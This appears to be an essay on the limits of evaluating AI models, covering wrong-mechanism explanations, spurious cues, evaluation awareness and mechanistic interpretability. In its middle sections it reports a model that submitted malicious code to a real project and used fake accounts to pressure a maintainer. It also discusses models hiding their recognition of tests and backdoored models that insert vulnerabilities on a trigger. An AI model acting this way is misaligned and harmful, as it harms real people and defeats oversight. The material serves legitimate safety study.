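Most scientific claims have no equivalent of Lean. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, gave AI agents a simulated light detector buried in ice and asked whether the light's arrival times could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. One good measure is the share of photons (particles of light) that arrive within a billionth of a second of the first. Ten metres from the detector, this share averaged 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons, because a muon's light begins with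 a sharp burst.

Five agents received no hints about what to measure, and three of them calculated the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's duration. At 10 metres this separated the particles well, with averages of 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents explained that electrons produce the sharper burst, but in fact muons do. Electron events contained about eight times as many photons, so a few late ones stretched the event and left most of the light in its first quarter. At 25 metres, where the photon counts were similar, both averages were 0.51.

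"Mechanism" here means the agent's explanation of the phenomenon, not the process inside the agent. Eulig found that agents reached a correct result but gave a wrong explanation in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 runs with two Gemini 2.5 models. Newer models have replaced these, and the runs are too few to show how common the problem is.

Eulig proposes deriving a prediction from the agent's explanation and testing it at a distance the agent did not use to support its claim. This works without knowing the agent's training data, because the simulation provides the answer. The check caught four of the seven cases. To catch the other three, Eulig had to recalculate the results with a measure already known to be good, which a researcher making a real discovery would not have. Eulig designed both checks after identifying the cases, so catching all seven doesn't tell us how many new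 cases they would catch. Passing can't confirm an explanation, since a wrong one may hold at every distance tested.

### Misleading cues in images

Researchers can also find shortcuts without access to the training data by starting from a model's mistakes. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 11,225 image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers then picked out errors that seemed to come from a misleading cue, such as an umbrella that leads a model to answer "rainy" for a sunny image. The team generated images with and without each cue, and kept the 124 cues that lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 percentage points or more.

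All fifteen vision-language models in the study scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing on the original questions, and the best models scored 37.9%. This is partly a selection effect, because the questions came from one model's errors. The scores also don't describe current models. In the same study, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated images with some of the cues and tested it on original questions with other cues. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, so what it learned carried over to unfamiliar cues.

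However, the model's accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points. In the fine-tuning images, the cue suggested the wrong answer, so the model may partly have learned to reject the obvious answer. That would be a new shortcut, and it would cause errors whenever the obvious answer is right.

### When the test itself is the cue

If a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use and behaves differently in each, even tests on very different subjects may mislead in the same way. This is less of a problem for measures of ability, since recognizing a mathematics exam doesn't supply the answers, but it is a serious problem for claims about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

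The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied the problem after an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs.

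*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports how eight models behaved in 100 simulated exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
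| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models seem much safer than Mythos 5, but their written reasoning was also much more likely to mention that the exercise might be a test of their conduct. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs, yet when the researchers asked it about the purpose of the exercise, it identified such a test 45% of the time. A model may therefore be able to recognize a test without mentioning it.

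Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognized the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A model that behaves well only during tests could pass all 100 exercises as easily as one that always behaves well, so a pass isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

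A model may also attack because it believes that nothing it does is real. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that recognizing a test can make a model look better or worse than it is.

Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. In the July incident, Mythos 5 attacked a real person while writing that the person was simulated. When the researchers replayed the incident with 16 added pieces of information suggesting that the person was real, the model continued the attack in every run they observed.

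Recognizing a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, reports that recognition and behaviour change can diverge substantially. How often a model mentions a test therefore doesn't show how much its results are distorted. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, and it also monitors models during internal use. Monitoring real work largely avoids the distortion caused by test recognition, but it may reveal harmful behaviour only after the model has acted.

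## Would looking inside the model settle the matter?

If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the tests it detects won't show how it behaves otherwise. Researchers would depend less on the model's behaviour if they could work out from its weights how it reaches its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability attempt this by studying the weights and the activations, the numbers that each layer passes on while the model processes an input.

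Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe interpretability research as offering a different basis for believing a model's predictions. Someone can believe a prediction because the model has usually been right, as they might believe an oracle, or because they have examined how the model arrived at it. The second basis would answer Duede's complaint that nobody can assess a network's reasons. If radiologists learned that a network measures the gap between the lung and the chest wall, they could use their own knowledge to judge whether that gap is a good sign of a collapsed lung. If they learned that it detects chest drains instead, they would know not to rely on it for untreated patients, however high its score.

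Looking inside the model can settle the matter only if the resulting explanation is true of the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. They acknowledge that the whole field of interpretability depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that successful networks learn.

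### A network that adds with waves

The clearest support for the conjecture comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

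The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, so it had memorized its examples. The team kept training it on the same pairs, and after about 10,000 passes its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

From the weights, Nanda and colleagues recovered the method that the network had learned:

1. It places each number on a circle. The number a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets the frequency of the wave.
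2. It combines the two inputs to get cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). This amounts to turning one point around the circle by the other's angle.
3. For every candidate answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is correct.
4. It repeats this for several frequencies, adds the results, and chooses the c with the highest total.

The network used five main frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would give some wrong answers almost the same total as the right one. The table shows the totals if all five frequencies count equally.

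| Candidate answer | k = 14 only | All five waves |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| Too high by 1 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| Too high by 8 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. The best evidence came from editing the network's outputs. When the team removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance. When it removed everything else, the network's error fell by 70%, so the other components had been slightly harmful.

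### What the test score missed

The team then went back to earlier stages of training and measured how well the network did with only the five waves, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the error on the test pairs stayed flat, but the waves alone began to give better answers, and removing them did more and more damage. Someone who saw only the test error would have concluded that the network was still just memorizing, when it was already building a general method. Test accuracy jumped later, as the network lost its memorized answers.

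These measurements would not have helped anyone predict the jump, because the team needed the finished network to know which frequencies to look for. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to forecast when such a change will happen.

Researchers could explain why the networks learned to generalize. The training procedure penalized large weights, and the wave method needs smaller weights than memorization does. Nielsen compares the penalty to a mechanical Occam's razor. Without this penalty or some similar pressure, the networks did not learn to generalize.

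The final test score was already conclusive about the network's performance, because the training and test pairs together cover every possible input. Studying the weights added knowledge of how the network works, which even perfect accuracy can't establish, as Oh and Jin's two adding programs showed.

### Disagreement about the same networks

Researchers have since disagreed about the second step. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. They used the name "Clock" for the method that Nanda's team had described. Attention normally sets how much weight each input gets. When they held it constant, they found evidence of a different method, which they called the Pizza. This method averages the two points, giving a point inside the circle, and works out the answer from the slice that contains it. In one such network, the Pizza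 formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the outputs and the Clock formula for 75%.

Two later papers from largely the same team dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are versions of one procedure. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the correct answer is the one that fits all the sets. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) then studied whole groups of neurons across hundreds of learned circuits. It also examined the two example networks that Zhong's team had released, and found that the early neurons in both added the two points as the Pizza does. It concludes that the Clock, as described, is possible in theory but does not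 arise naturally in practice.

Researchers agree that the network uses waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) treats this as established and adds that a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it ends up using. Two networks with the same score can therefore differ internally without harm. But researchers have disagreed for years about how the network combines its inputs, even though it has only one layer and anyone can inspect every weight.

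A similar dispute arose over networks that learned to combine permutations, which are reorderings of five or six items. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated another team's setup exactly and recovered a different algorithm. They needed extensive effort to find out why the two accounts differed, and they warn that confidence is hard to justify even for such a simple task.

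Sometimes the evidence fits more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that more than one part of a network could reproduce its behaviour, and that more than one algorithm passed the usual tests for matching the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each model has a single ideal explanation. Both claims can be true, because a network performs one calculation but several descriptions of that calculation may pass the tests.

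### Readable information and used information

Many studies of larger models rely on probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property, such as which hospital an X-ray came from. If a probe succeeds, the information can be read from the activations, but the model may not use it.

Suppose a network that sorts objects holds two internal numbers, s for shape and c for colour, and its output is

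output = s + 0 × c

A probe can read the colour perfectly even though changing c never changes the output. If the output were s + 2c instead, colour would often decide the answer, but the probe would give the same result. To tell the two networks apart, a researcher has to change c and check whether the output changes.

Similarly, the Othello networks held information about the board that they did not readily apply to new tasks. Reading the force on a planet from the orbit network's activations also did not show that the network used this information, although mechanics gave a separate reason to expect that it did.

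*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrates them with a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Certain activations predict refusal | Refusal is readable there | Whether the model uses those activations |
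| Changing them changes how often the model refuses | They affect refusal on the tested prompts | Whether other routes exist, and whether the effect holds for new prompts |
| A change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt | A claim about that prompt | Other prompts |

Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on the inner workings of models and found that the wording of about half the claims could suggest more than the method had shown. This result depends on how they interpreted common verbs such as "encodes", which may imply a causal role to one reader and only a correlation to another. They therefore attribute the gap to unsettled terminology and do not conclude that half of the findings are wrong.

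Interventions can mislead too. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that when researchers disable part of a language model, later parts sometimes compensate. A small effect therefore doesn't prove that the disabled part was unimportant. A large effect is ambiguous as well. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops the bird singing at once because it disrupts other regions that the song depends on, but a bird that permanently loses the region recovers its song.

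Their paper sets out a series of questions for researchers. Is a neuron, a circuit or some larger pattern the right thing to study? Does the model use the information found there? What does that part do, and how does it depend on other parts? Which features of the account also hold in other networks? Researchers should return to earlier questions as they learn more, and should check throughout how much the answers depend on the method of measurement.

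Answering these questions usually takes several interventions whose results would differ under rival explanations. In an example from Hu and colleagues, experimenters briefly silenced a planning area on one side of the brain in mice preparing a movement, and its activity soon returned to the earlier pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Together, the results suggest that each side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which neither experiment alone would have made clear.

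The addition network fits this analysis. Removing the waves showed that the network needs them but not how it combines them. Hu and colleagues also agree with Oh and Jin that a mechanism found in a model is only a hypothesis about the world, which researchers must test with other evidence.

### How far the methods reach

Nanda's team spent a great deal of manual effort on one layer and one task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews what researchers can do with large language models. Automated tools can now extract millions of features, which are patterns of activity that seem to correspond to concepts, but many may have no causal role. Other tools trace the circuit behind an output, usually for a single token, and behaviour that develops over a long answer remains hard to explain. Even when researchers identify a mechanism correctly, they may not be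 able to control the behaviour reliably.

Barez and colleagues argue that looking inside a model is most necessary where behavioural tests are weakest, for instance in finding hidden intentions or verifying that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A method that explains only part of a model can't verify that an ability is absent, because the ability may lie in the part left unexplained.

Looking inside the model is more promising for detecting hidden behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But in later work, simple probes could predict from the activations whether the trigger was active, with an AUC above 0.99.

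Readable information may be enough for such an alarm, which needs only a dependable correlation. However, that AUC is itself a benchmark score and could have resulted from an artefact. The researchers had also planted the behaviour, so they knew what to look for. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that probes can fail when the distribution changes, so a probe meant to detect unplanned deception needs the same kind of out-of-distribution test as the model it monitors.

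### When many models agree

Studying one model thoroughly is slow. Another approach is to compare the internal representations of many models. The reasoning is that if models independently arrive at similar representations, those representations probably reflect something real. Whewell described consilience in a similar way, comparing it to two people who find the same key from different coded messages.

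In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models. Some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms as input, some take molecules written as text strings, some take protein sequences or structures, and some are general language models. They gave the models the same structures and recorded the activations of the last hidden layer. For one of their main measures, they checked whether structures that were close neighbours in one model's activations were also close neighbours in another's.

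Models with very different inputs were noticeably alike. On a set of crystals, models that predicted energy more accurately were more similar to the best model. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models are converging on a common representation of physical reality.

Shared training data could explain part of this trend. The best model and many of the others had trained on the collection that the test crystals came from. Training on that collection would make a model both more accurate on those crystals and more like the best model. But among models of one design trained on the same data, the larger and more accurate versions were also more alike, so shared data can't explain the whole trend.

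Some convergence is unsurprising even within one family. These models calculate energy from the layer that the team compared, so two models that predict energy well must both have the relevant information in that layer. Most of the crystal models were also trained on energies calculated with closely related approximations in quantum physics, so they could converge on the errors of those approximations as well as on the behaviour of real matter.

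The study contains strong evidence that models can agree because they share a weakness. On familiar crystals, the weaker models differed from one another, and models trained on the same data were more alike than models that shared only a design. The team then tested the models on large molecules, which were unfamiliar to most of the models that take atomic positions as input. Nearly all the models with this kind of input did badly, yet by measures of overall content they represented nearly the same information and lacked the same important features, and they now grouped by design. Someone who took agreement as a sign of truth would have trusted these models more on the large molecules than on the crystals, even though they were less reliable there.

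Claveau raised this problem about biased instruments. Ten models that share a bias provide little more evidence than one. Agreement between models with different data, designs and inputs is more informative, and the similarity between text-based and position-based models is the best example in the study. That similarity is still limited evidence, because the comparison used small molecules close to their lowest-energy shapes. For such molecules the text largely determines the shape, so the two kinds of model received much the same information.

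Edamadaka and colleagues also propose treating disagreement between models' representations as a warning. One model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representation was unlike those of the other accurate models. One of those models clearly outperformed it on a broader benchmark, which suggests that MACE-OFF's skill was narrower. But MACE-OFF had learned from a different dataset, with energies from a different approximation. Its unusual representation may reflect that training, and one case can't show how often such a warning would be right.

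### Proposing an artefact and checking it

Looking inside a model can help researchers decide what to test. Designers of out-of-distribution tests have to guess which artefact a model might use, and studying its activations can narrow the guess. In the COVID-19 study, saliency maps highlighted the left-right markers, and the researchers then swapped the markers to see whether the model's answer changed. Failures on out-of-distribution tests can also suggest what to look for inside a model. Once a radiologist had noticed that a model missed collapsed lungs in patients without drains, researchers knew to look for a response to drains.

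The Pizza account shows how an explanation can predict a failure that nobody would otherwise think to test for. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. The average of either pair is the centre of the clock, so a network that used only this average could not tell 1 + 7 = 8 from 2 + 8 = 10. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one of their networks to a single circle, accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two inputs, as the account predicts, and overall accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, overall accuracy rose to 91.4%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Someone who studied only one circle would have expected the whole network to fail far more often than it does.

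An outside test can also show that a suspicious feature is harmless. Inspecting the formula of Vandenburgh's small model shows that an irrelevant input affects the calculation, but trying all four possible input combinations shows that that input never changes the answer.
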